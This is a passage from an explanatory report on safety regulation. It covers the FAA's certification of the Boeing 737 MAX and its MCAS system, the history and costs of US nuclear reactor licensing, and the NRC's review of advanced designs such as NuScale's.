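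Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after making MCAS more powerful. Its military tanker already had a safer version of the system, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### What the FAA knew

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan. At least four employees with this authority also knew about the ten-second simulator result. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

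On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

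Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators of the change "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen the new version operate during test flights. The official could still be unaware of the change, because different parts of the agency knew different things. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the expanded system. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers, which it uses to work through difficult points in a design, and none was about MCAS.

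Delegation explains only part of this failure. The FAA kept control of the two main safety assessments covering MCAS until the last months of the programme, and delegated final approval of them in December 2016 and January 2017. After the first crash, the FAA's Boeing office drafted a review that found the company had not broken the rules when it certified MCAS. If the draft was right, a larger FAA staff applying the same rules might also have approved the system.

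### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a used sensor to a Lion Air MAX. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, so it read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some warning messages but not the stabiliser problem or how the crew had solved it. The next morning, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the design of MCAS, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the faulty sensor and the crew's performance.

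The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to cut the motor's power, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the plane keep flying.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off, which caused MCAS to lower the nose. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a role but objected that the report included too little about the crew's actions.

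China grounded the MAX on 11 March. By the next day Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Singapore and several other countries had done the same. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March. The FAA followed at three that afternoon, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage suggested MCAS could have been active. The House committee describes the FAA as the last aviation authority to ground the aircraft.

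Fear of blame can make officials slow to approve a product. It may also make them slow to withdraw approval, because doing so suggests that the approval was a mistake. This may partly explain the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX, though its officials said they were waiting for data. Other countries' regulators could protect their own passengers without the FAA's agreement, just as European drug regulators were free to reject aducanumab.

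A later FAA review (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated activations and the system's power over the stabiliser among the MAX's safety issues. The new software compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, and required simulator training for its pilots.

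### Was the FAA captured?

In a report, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Committee Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The best evidence for capture comes from disputes unrelated to MCAS. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over protection of the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a 2020 survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

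The approval of MCAS looks more like a failure of expertise. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the international reviewers found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX, who had "inadequate awareness" of the system. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate, and in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law at the industry's urging that pushed the agency to delegate more. As with the Civil Aeronautics Board, it is hard to tell whether the agency was captured by industry or was obeying Congress.

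### The 2020 Act and the door plug

Congress reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems, and it must approve each member of a company's certification unit. The act also forbids managers to interfere with those employees' work for the FAA. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

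The act also gave manufacturers until December 2022 to get new airliners approved without a modern alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were going to miss that deadline, and Congress exempted them days beforehand on condition that Boeing add other safeguards to the whole MAX fleet. The exemption saved Boeing from an expensive redesign and airlines from having a version of the 737 with a different cockpit from the others.

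In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Several people had minor injuries, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates American accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers and faulted the FAA's oversight of the factory. The approved design was sound, so a stricter review of the type certificate would not have prevented the accident.

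The FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap it raised to 42 in October 2025. It had already stopped Boeing's employees from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let them issue these certificates again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years from June 2025, so company employees kept most of their role in certifying designs.

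On 20 October 2026 the FAA announced that it had certified the MAX 10, which Ryan describes as the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 act. Boeing had orders for 1,555 of them. It was the last version of the MAX awaiting approval, and its certification had taken five years, according to Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*. Part of the delay came from having to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. The approval also triggered the deadlines for safeguards that Congress had required. From October 2027, every newly built 737 must have a system that handles false angle readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029 to modify the MAX aircraft they already fly.

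### Why flying became safer

The MAX crashes came during a long decline in the risk of flying. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that the risk of death each time a passenger boarded a scheduled flight worldwide fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. In the United States, no airliner crashed with heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

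No study separates certification's contribution to aviation safety from that of other changes. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. In the early 1980s, airlines began training crews to question a captain's mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report. Electronic systems now warn crews of high ground and other aircraft.

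Airlines all over the world fly the same few certified designs, yet by Barnett's figures the risk of death between 2018 and 2022 was more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Operational differences in training, maintenance, airports and air traffic control probably account for most of this gap, which is too large for design approval to explain.

But certification also helps spread what investigators learn. When an accident exposes a flaw, the FAA can order owners to repair every aircraft of that type and can change the rules for later designs. For example, after a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the FAA eventually required airliners to have systems that make such explosions less likely. Without a regulator to enforce the lesson, only some manufacturers and airlines would have acted on it. This part of certification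 continues for as long as an aircraft flies, and it has probably contributed more to the fall in deaths than the original approval has.

### Small aircraft and the cost of approval

The charge that regulation stifles innovation is strongest for small aircraft, because a company that expects to sell a few dozen light aircraft a year cannot spread the cost of certification over thousands of expensive aircraft, as an airliner manufacturer can. The Cessna 172, a four-seat trainer that the FAA's predecessor certified in 1955, is still in production. Congress found in 2013 that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old, and it blamed outdated certification rules for a lack of new designs.

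The certification rules prescribed design features in detail, so a manufacturer with a better idea often had to negotiate special conditions or prove that its design was equally safe. Electronic instruments that could have prevented accidents cost much more in certified form than in the versions sold for home-built aircraft, so many owners of older aircraft kept their old instruments. In such cases, a rule meant to ensure quality could make flying more dangerous.

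Certification was not the only reason for the shortage of new designs. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and the certification rules had changed far too little to explain that collapse. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed lawsuits over accidents, some involving decades-old aircraft. It started again after Congress limited manufacturers' liability for older aircraft in 1994.

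Congress told the FAA in 2013 to simplify Part 23, the section of its rules that covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. The new version, in force since August 2017, states the result a design must achieve and lets the manufacturer propose how to achieve it, often by following standards that industry committees write and the FAA accepts. For example, a rule might require pilots to have clear warning of a stall without specifying the device that gives it. The requirements also depend on how many passengers an aircraft carries and how fast it flies, so a two-seater faces fewer than a commuter aircraft. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA had no measures to show whether the change was working.

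The FAA went further in July 2025 with a rule called MOSAIC, short for Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification. Since 2004, makers of two-seaters weighing up to 1,320 pounds, or slightly more for seaplanes, had been able to declare that their aircraft met industry standards instead of getting a type certificate. MOSAIC replaced the weight limit with a limit on stalling speed and opened the option to aeroplanes with up to four seats, including electric ones. The manufacturing rules took effect in July 2026, too recently for accident statistics to show whether these aircraft are as safe as certified ones.

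Home-built aircraft, which also fly without a type certificate, made up about 10% of the light aircraft fleet in 2011 but had 21% of its fatal accidents. These figures are an imperfect guide to the risks under MOSAIC, because amateurs assemble home-built aircraft and often fly them in riskier ways, whereas MOSAIC covers factory-built aircraft that must meet agreed standards. The FAA accepts more risk for a pilot with one or two companions than for an airline passenger, who has no way to judge the aircraft. This lets small manufacturers try new designs without weakening the rules for airliners.

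## Nuclear licensing and the cost of building reactors

In the 1970s, American regulators let companies start building nuclear power plants before finishing the designs, then changed the safety requirements during construction. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, can normally rely on the rules in force when they apply. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an article from a Washington think tank, reports that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and that plants begun ten years later cost about nine times as much. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise regulation caused.

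### A promoter that was also the regulator

After the Second World War the federal government kept a monopoly on nuclear technology, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) managed. In 1954 Congress passed a law opening the technology to private companies, mostly because it feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. The law required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from the reactors' hazards. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry before it was established. The AEC soon permitted an experimental type of reactor in Michigan despite reservations from its panel of outside safety experts.

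*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's official history, concludes that these duties "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. The dispute over emergency cooling shows why. If a large pipe bursts, a reactor can lose its cooling water, and the fuel can melt even after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating it. An emergency system is supposed to flood the core. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The test core was 9 inches long, versus 144 inches in a power reactor, so the full-sized system might have worked better. But the AEC had been diverting money from this research to a new type of reactor it was promoting, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional oversight committee.

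In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". Critics went further and wanted a separate regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power. President Nixon also wanted a separate agency, but he wanted it to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. Congress split the AEC in 1974. The following January, the NRC took over regulation and a new energy research agency took over development.

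*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes the AEC, the power companies and the congressional committee as allies who all benefited from the old arrangement. This resembles regulatory capture, but Congress had ordered the AEC to promote the industry, much as it had ordered the Civil Aeronautics Board to limit competition. The AEC could favour power companies simply by doing that part of its job.

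### Permission to build, then permission to operate

A power company needed a construction permit and then an operating licence from the AEC. It first described the site and the proposed plant in a preliminary safety report, which AEC staff and outside experts reviewed. The AEC issued the construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant there without undue risk. The company then completed the design during construction, filed a final safety report and applied for the licence to load fuel and operate. The AEC chose this system because reactor technology was still new, and it did not want to delay construction until it had answered every safety question.

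Companies could start building early, but they took a large risk, because they might have poured the concrete and borrowed most of the money by the time the AEC decided what the plant needed.

The system came under strain when orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967. General Electric and Westinghouse had attracted buyers by offering complete plants at fixed prices, but lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Comparisons that start from those prices therefore exaggerate the later rise in costs. Buyers also ordered plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200. Larger cores give off more heat after shutdown, and experts could no longer be sure that the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor, would hold if the fuel melted. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload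 grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

### Requirements that changed during construction

A law that took effect in January 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery of the Act". The ruling required the AEC to assess each plant's environmental effects itself, including effects other than radiation. Schlesinger chose not to appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for about 18 months.

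Benson found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months to review. Applications pending at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Reviews for operating licences lengthened from 21 months before the ruling to 82 for applications filed after it. The ruling did not cause all of the increase, since reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s. The figures for operating licences also partly reflect slow construction, because the AEC timed those reviews to end when the plant was completed.

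Technical requirements were changing too. In 1970 the AEC began to publish regulatory guides, which described designs and construction methods its staff would accept. Companies did not have to follow them, but doing so improved their chances of approval. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, in a 1981 book quoted by IFP, counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The increase in guides overstates the growth in requirements, because many early guides may have explained existing rules. Revisions are better evidence of instability, because they changed advice the staff had already given. By Benson's count, revisions to guides on plant design and construction began in 1972 and peaked at 30 in 1978.

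Some of the changes corrected serious oversights. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near California's San Andreas fault. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Komanoff writes that companies had to strengthen structures against earthquakes and separate main and backup systems so that one fire could not disable both. He cites an estimate by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, that changes during the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

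On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel did not make the problem clear, and operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

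The NRC issued no operating licences until February 1980. It tightened operator training, stationed more inspectors at plants and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles. IFP cites an estimate that the new safety requirements added 10% to a new plant's labour costs and 15% to its material costs. Companies with unfinished plants had to fit the changes into work they had already done. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which had received its construction permit in 1973, could not convince New York State that people could evacuate. It eventually agreed not to operate the plant in return for state concessions.

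### Rework, idle workers and interest

Suppose a new rule requires an extra pipe that has to pass through a beam. If the beam hasn't been built, the engineer adds a hole to the drawing. If it is already in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it. If it cannot take a hole, engineers have to reroute the pipe, which may disturb equipment already installed. Other workers may have to stop while the engineers decide what to do, and a large site could employ 5,000 workers. Because companies could not predict how much work there would be, they often agreed to pay contractors whatever the work cost, which gave the contractors little reason to economise.

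In a 1980 study, craft workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing materials or tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Late changes can cause all of these losses, but so can bad planning.

Delays become more expensive as a plant nears completion because the company is paying interest on more debt. If it has borrowed $1 billion at 10%, a $5 million change that delays opening by a year costs another $100 million in interest. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites government figures that put interest at about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Even if the building work had cost the same in both periods, the larger share of interest would have raised the total by about 86%.

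### What Eash-Gates and colleagues found

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it overnight and so pay no interest during construction. They adjusted the costs of 107 American plants for inflation and found that the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders gain experience.

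Averages could hide savings within a single design, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard reactor designs the United States had built in large numbers. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor could differ in other ways, so the comparison did not fully test whether building identical plants saves money.

To find where the money went, they compared government estimates for one type of plant, built around a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, in 1976 and 1987. The estimates divided its cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of workers. They calculated each account's share of the increase as:

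share = (account's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) ÷ (plant's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976)

Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase in plant costs. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. They exclude the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. If supervision rose by $200 per kilowatt and the whole plant by $1,000, for example, supervision would account for 20% of the increase.

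Indirect costs and regulatory costs only partly overlap. A new safety rule may require more engineers and inspectors, but a badly managed project also needs supervisors for longer. Some regulatory costs are direct, such as the extra steel in a stronger wall. In its commentary on the accounts, the government blamed new rules, designers' reactions to them, rework and low morale, but did not say how much each contributed.

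Eash-Gates and colleagues did estimate an effect of safety rules, but only for the containment building. Its direct costs made up 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. They modelled the cost of each cubic metre of the structure as:

cost = price of materials + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour

If workers install half as much in an hour, the labour cost per unit doubles. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete workers installed per hour fell by about 50%, and the amount of steel fell by about 40%. From 1987 to 2017, further cost increases came mainly from a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

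The researchers then used engineering knowledge to assign these changes to causes, and checked their choices against patents and journal articles. They attributed about 30% of the increase in the building's direct costs from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, and roughly another 30% to research and development. They attributed most of the rest to declining performance on site from causes that regulators had not directly imposed. The 30% for safety may be too low, because the new design also had safety aims, but applying it to the whole plant would require further evidence. IFP mistakenly applies it without that evidence when it reports that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988.

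### Larger and smaller estimates

Other researchers have attributed much larger cost increases to regulation. According to IFP, Paik and Schriver found in a 1980 study that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%. This is compatible with the containment study because that study starts in 1976, when many of the new requirements were already in place.

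Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor construction costs around the world in a 2016 paper, and Nordhaus describes the American results in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. Reactors completed under the rules that followed the Calvert Cliffs decision took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25% more. Reactors that were unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and completed later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors completed before it.

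The second comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident. Projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so the later group would have cost more even without new rules. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues criticised the paper for relying on overnight costs, which leave out the interest that delays add, and for including early demonstration reactors. In 2007 Koomey and Nathan Hultman had published an analysis of American plants in which costs rose both before and after Three Mile Island. The accident therefore cannot explain the whole rise, but regulation still might, because requirements had been changing since about 1970.

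The estimate for delays in licensing hearings is much smaller. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. Some of the objections that opponents raised at hearings caused long delays, which added as much as 10% to a plant's cost, but opponents could not force major changes in design. The longest delays came when they challenged the AEC's rules on emergencies, which the boards hearing individual cases refused to reconsider. Cohen expected the delays to continue until Congress decided how much risk was acceptable.

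### Management, demand and interest rates

Power companies caused some of their own problems by starting construction with incomplete designs, a practice criticised by Koomey and Hultman, among others. The two-step system allowed this but did not require it. Most of the companies were local monopolies whose state regulators set electricity prices to cover their costs, so they had less reason to control spending than a company with competitors. Work slowed five to six times as much at nuclear sites as in American construction generally, so a national decline in building skills explains little of the problem. The comparison does not show how much of the slowdown came from poor management and how much from regulation.

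In the 1960s demand for electricity was doubling every ten years or less. When utilities lowered their forecasts in the 1970s, many no longer needed the plants they had begun. Some slowed or paused construction, but they still owed interest on what they had borrowed. By the 1980s high interest rates, weaker demand and overspent budgets had led utilities to abandon many unfinished reactors, and they had ordered no new ones since 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". Regulation contributed by lengthening construction, but it did not set interest rates or reduce demand.

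### France, South Korea and Vogtle

France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, at much lower cost than the United States and 2.6 years faster on average. The head of its state-owned power company said that when an engineer had a good idea during construction, the company saved it for the next series of plants. Later plants of a given French design tended to be cheaper than earlier ones, but costs rose with each new design. South Korea is the only country where costs seem to have fallen steadily, though no independent auditor has checked its power company's figures. The MIT Climate Portal reports that South Korea, China, India and Russia now build plants for less than $3,000 per kilowatt.

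These countries have nuclear regulators too, so needing a licence does not by itself make reactors as expensive as American ones. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of stable rules, because in France and South Korea the state has owned the power company and planned a long series of reactors, which also gave builders steady practice and cheaper finance.

The NRC later offered companies a single licence to build and operate a reactor, based on a complete design. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were among the first to use it. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts their cost at about $35 billion, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. Another late requirement contributed to the overrun. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the design, a new NRC rule on aircraft strikes forced the company to change the containment building.

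The single licence also caused problems. Fixing the design in advance saves money only if workers can build it, and this design was hard to build because equipment was packed too closely together. Each departure from it needed more approvals than under the old system. Other delays had little to do with the licence. Factory-made sections arrived late or did not fit, and misplaced steel bars in the concrete delayed work by six months.

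### What safety did the money buy?

Benson tested whether reactors that had spent longer under review were safer in operation. The measure was the number of events that each of 115 reactors had to report to the NRC between 1984 and 2020, such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. The analysis compared reactors of similar age and allowed for differences in size, ownership and builders' experience. In its main result:

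number of reports ∝ (length of operating-licence review)^(−0.4)

Reviews became 3.9 times as long after Calvert Cliffs, which corresponds to 42% fewer reports (3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58). Longer reviews for construction permits were not associated with fewer reports. The number of documents that state governments filed in licensing cases also had no association with the number of reports, although cases with more of these documents took longer.

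Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Owners of slow projects might also have been more careful, although the result hardly changed after a further adjustment for construction time and cost. Few of the reported events were serious. Reactors also improved after they opened, and a typical one filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. But the method cannot detect the benefit of a rule that applied to every reactor at once, such as the AEC's 1973 emergency cooling standards, which also covered operating plants.

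Nordhaus argues that the rules adopted after Three Mile Island brought little benefit, because the accident did no detectable harm to public health even without them. Two decades of studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But regulators had thought such an accident almost impossible, and the public escaped harm largely because of the containment building, a costly safety feature. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which had no containment building, exploded in 1986 and contaminated large areas. The NRC also discovered that valves had failed in similar ways at other plants before Three Mile Island, and that nobody had passed on the warning. Collecting and sharing such reports costs far less than rebuilding half-finished plants.

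A full account would also include the people harmed by pollution from coal plants that ran in place of delayed or cancelled reactors. As with patients who die waiting for a drug, nobody can identify these victims.

### The licence and the changing rules

Cohen's 10% is the best available guide to what the licensing process itself cost, and it applies to the cases with the worst delays. Changing requirements probably cost much more, because they added equipment and rework as well as time. However, most estimates of their cost combine the cost of a stricter standard with the cost of imposing it late. If a fire barrier would cost $10 million in the original design and $40 million in a half-built plant, the stricter standard accounts for $10 million and changing the rules during construction accounts for the other $30 million. Paik and Schriver's 176% includes both, and no study described here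 separates them.

The US Navy's experience suggests that stable reactor designs can reduce the extra cost but not the basic cost. The Navy has strict safety standards and used one reactor design in 98 submarines. It has often controlled its building costs better than power companies have, yet a 1961 study estimated that a nuclear-powered surface ship would cost about one and a half times as much as an oil-fired one.

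The two-step licence made late changes more likely by letting companies build before anyone had settled the design. But the NRC could have ordered the same changes under a single licence, as it did with Westinghouse's containment building, or through safety rules that required no licence. Exempting plants already under construction from new rules would have saved money, but after the Browns Ferry fire it would have meant finishing other plants in which a single fire could disable both the main safety systems and their backups.

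## Licensing new reactor designs

Power companies in the 1970s struggled with safety requirements that changed during construction. Companies with new types of reactor have instead struggled because many requirements assume an older type. In 1956 the AEC issued Part 50, the rules that contain the two-step licence. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which contains the single licence to build and operate. Every commercial reactor now running in the United States uses ordinary water to cool its core, and regulators wrote both sets of rules mainly for such reactors.

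### Rules that assume water

A water-cooled reactor keeps its water under high pressure, and much of it turns to steam if a large pipe breaks. The rules on emergency cooling and containment buildings deal with that danger.

Some newer designs use liquid metal, molten salt or helium gas as a coolant instead of water. GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) explains that liquid metals stay at atmospheric pressure even when very hot, which puts less stress on the reactor's main parts. A leak of liquid sodium would not fill the building with high-pressure steam. But sodium reacts violently with water and burns in air, and rules about broken water pipes don't cover those dangers.

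A company with such a design had to ask for an exemption from each requirement that did not fit. It had to explain why its reactor did not need the requirement or how the reactor achieved the same purpose in another way, and NRC staff had to review the explanation. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) calls this process cumbersome. The process gave an advantage to established makers of conventional reactors, who could follow the existing rules.

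Even a water-cooled design could fit the NRC's review process badly. The American company NuScale designed a small reactor in which water circulates by gravity and natural convection, without pumps. It was the first design the NRC had reviewed that did not depend on electricity for safety. The staff usually reviewed electrical systems separately. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), that review could not work properly until reviewers had finished with several other systems, because only those could show whether a loss of power mattered for safety.

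### Estimating the chance of an accident

A prescriptive rule lists features a plant must have, such as two backup generators. Risk-informed regulation instead sets requirements partly by the estimated probability and consequences of accidents. Its aim, according to the NRC definition that GAO cites, is to match a rule's burden to its importance for safety.

The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and work out what would happen if each safeguard then worked or failed. For each chain of failures that ends in damage to the core, they calculate:

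frequency of core damage = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

Here *f* is how often the first event happens, and each *p* is the probability that the next safeguard fails, given the failures before it. Adding the results for all the chains gives a total for the plant.

Take an imaginary plant that loses power from the grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 2,500. But a single cause, such as a fire that burns both sets of cables, could also disable the pair. If that happens one time in 1,000, the plant loses both generators in about 1.4 of every 1,000 power cuts. Suppose that the crew then fails to restore power in time to save the core one time in ten. The frequency of core damage from this chain is:

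0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007 a year

That is about once in 143,000 years. The calculation also shows which improvements are worth paying for. A third generator would nearly eliminate the independent failures but would not help if the fire disabled all three, so it would lower the frequency by only 28%. Moving the cables apart would lower it by 36% if that halved the chance of a shared failure. Neither change would make a reactor that can cool itself without electricity much safer, and a rule requiring backup generators there would add cost for almost no benefit.

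These estimates are only as good as the list of accidents and the failure rates that go into them. Boeing's analysis of MCAS assumed pilots would react within seconds, and regulators before Three Mile Island thought such an accident almost impossible. Engineers know how often diesel generators fail because industry has used them for decades. GAO noted that companies had done only limited testing of advanced reactor technologies, so the failure rates of their new parts are much less certain. A prescriptive rule gives some protection against a mistaken calculation, because it applies even when engineers are sure they don't need it.

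### What NuScale spent and what the NRC charged

In December 2016 NuScale asked the NRC to certify its reactor design. Certification would let power companies use the design at different sites without repeating the whole design review. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned. NuScale reportedly spent more than $500 million developing the design and preparing the application.

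Such a total includes more than the price of a licence. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, Bradford, who ran the NRC branch for advanced reactors, complained that people had mistaken an $800 million estimate for another project for the price of its licence, and said that most of that money would go on developing and testing the reactor.

NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the staff time spent on six completed design certifications. It ranged from 108,000 to 257,104 hours, with an average of 179,395. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average review would cost:

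179,395 × $317 ≈ $57 million

The shortest review would cost about $34 million and the longest about $82 million. These sums exclude contractors, for whom the NRC had no figures, and any staff work before a company applied. They are not NuScale's actual bill, but they agree fairly well with Bradford's figure of $50–75 million for large water-cooled reactors, and they suggest that fees make up roughly a tenth of a total like NuScale's.

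As with new drugs, most of the cost of approval comes from producing the evidence, so regulation may have been expensive even though the fees were small. NRC rules require an applicant to demonstrate that each safety feature works and that the features work together. A careful company would test its emergency valves before selling a reactor, but it might run fewer tests and document them less thoroughly if no regulator checked. The $500 million includes both work NuScale would have done anyway and work it did only for the NRC, and the total alone does not show how much went to each.

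NuScale caused some of the extra work in its review. When it applied, it had not finished designing the reactor's pipes or testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system. The tests led to many design changes, which the staff had to review. NuScale also asked for 60 days to answer the staff's questions instead of the 30 they had proposed, and met the longer deadline only about 70% of the time.

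The NRC's report also criticizes the agency. The NRC gave NuScale no estimate of the hours it would bill, and exceeded its own internal estimates. Reviewers in separate divisions did not always know how much a component mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, so they spent too long on some minor ones. NuScale said the staff had rarely used risk estimates to relax prescriptive requirements, even where the estimates showed that the reactor was safe enough. It also complained that requirements grew from one applicant to the next because companies could not appeal the staff's early interpretations of the rules. The staff rejected NuScale's proposal for a formal appeal process because they thought it would take more time and money. Companies could already take disagreements to senior managers or the commissioners.

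A company with a less familiar design might also have to pay for the regulator's staff to learn about it. Rod Adams, the founder of a defunct reactor company, calculated in a comment on Bradford's article that a developer might pay $5,600 an hour to teach 20 NRC staff about its technology.

### Congress and the president order changes

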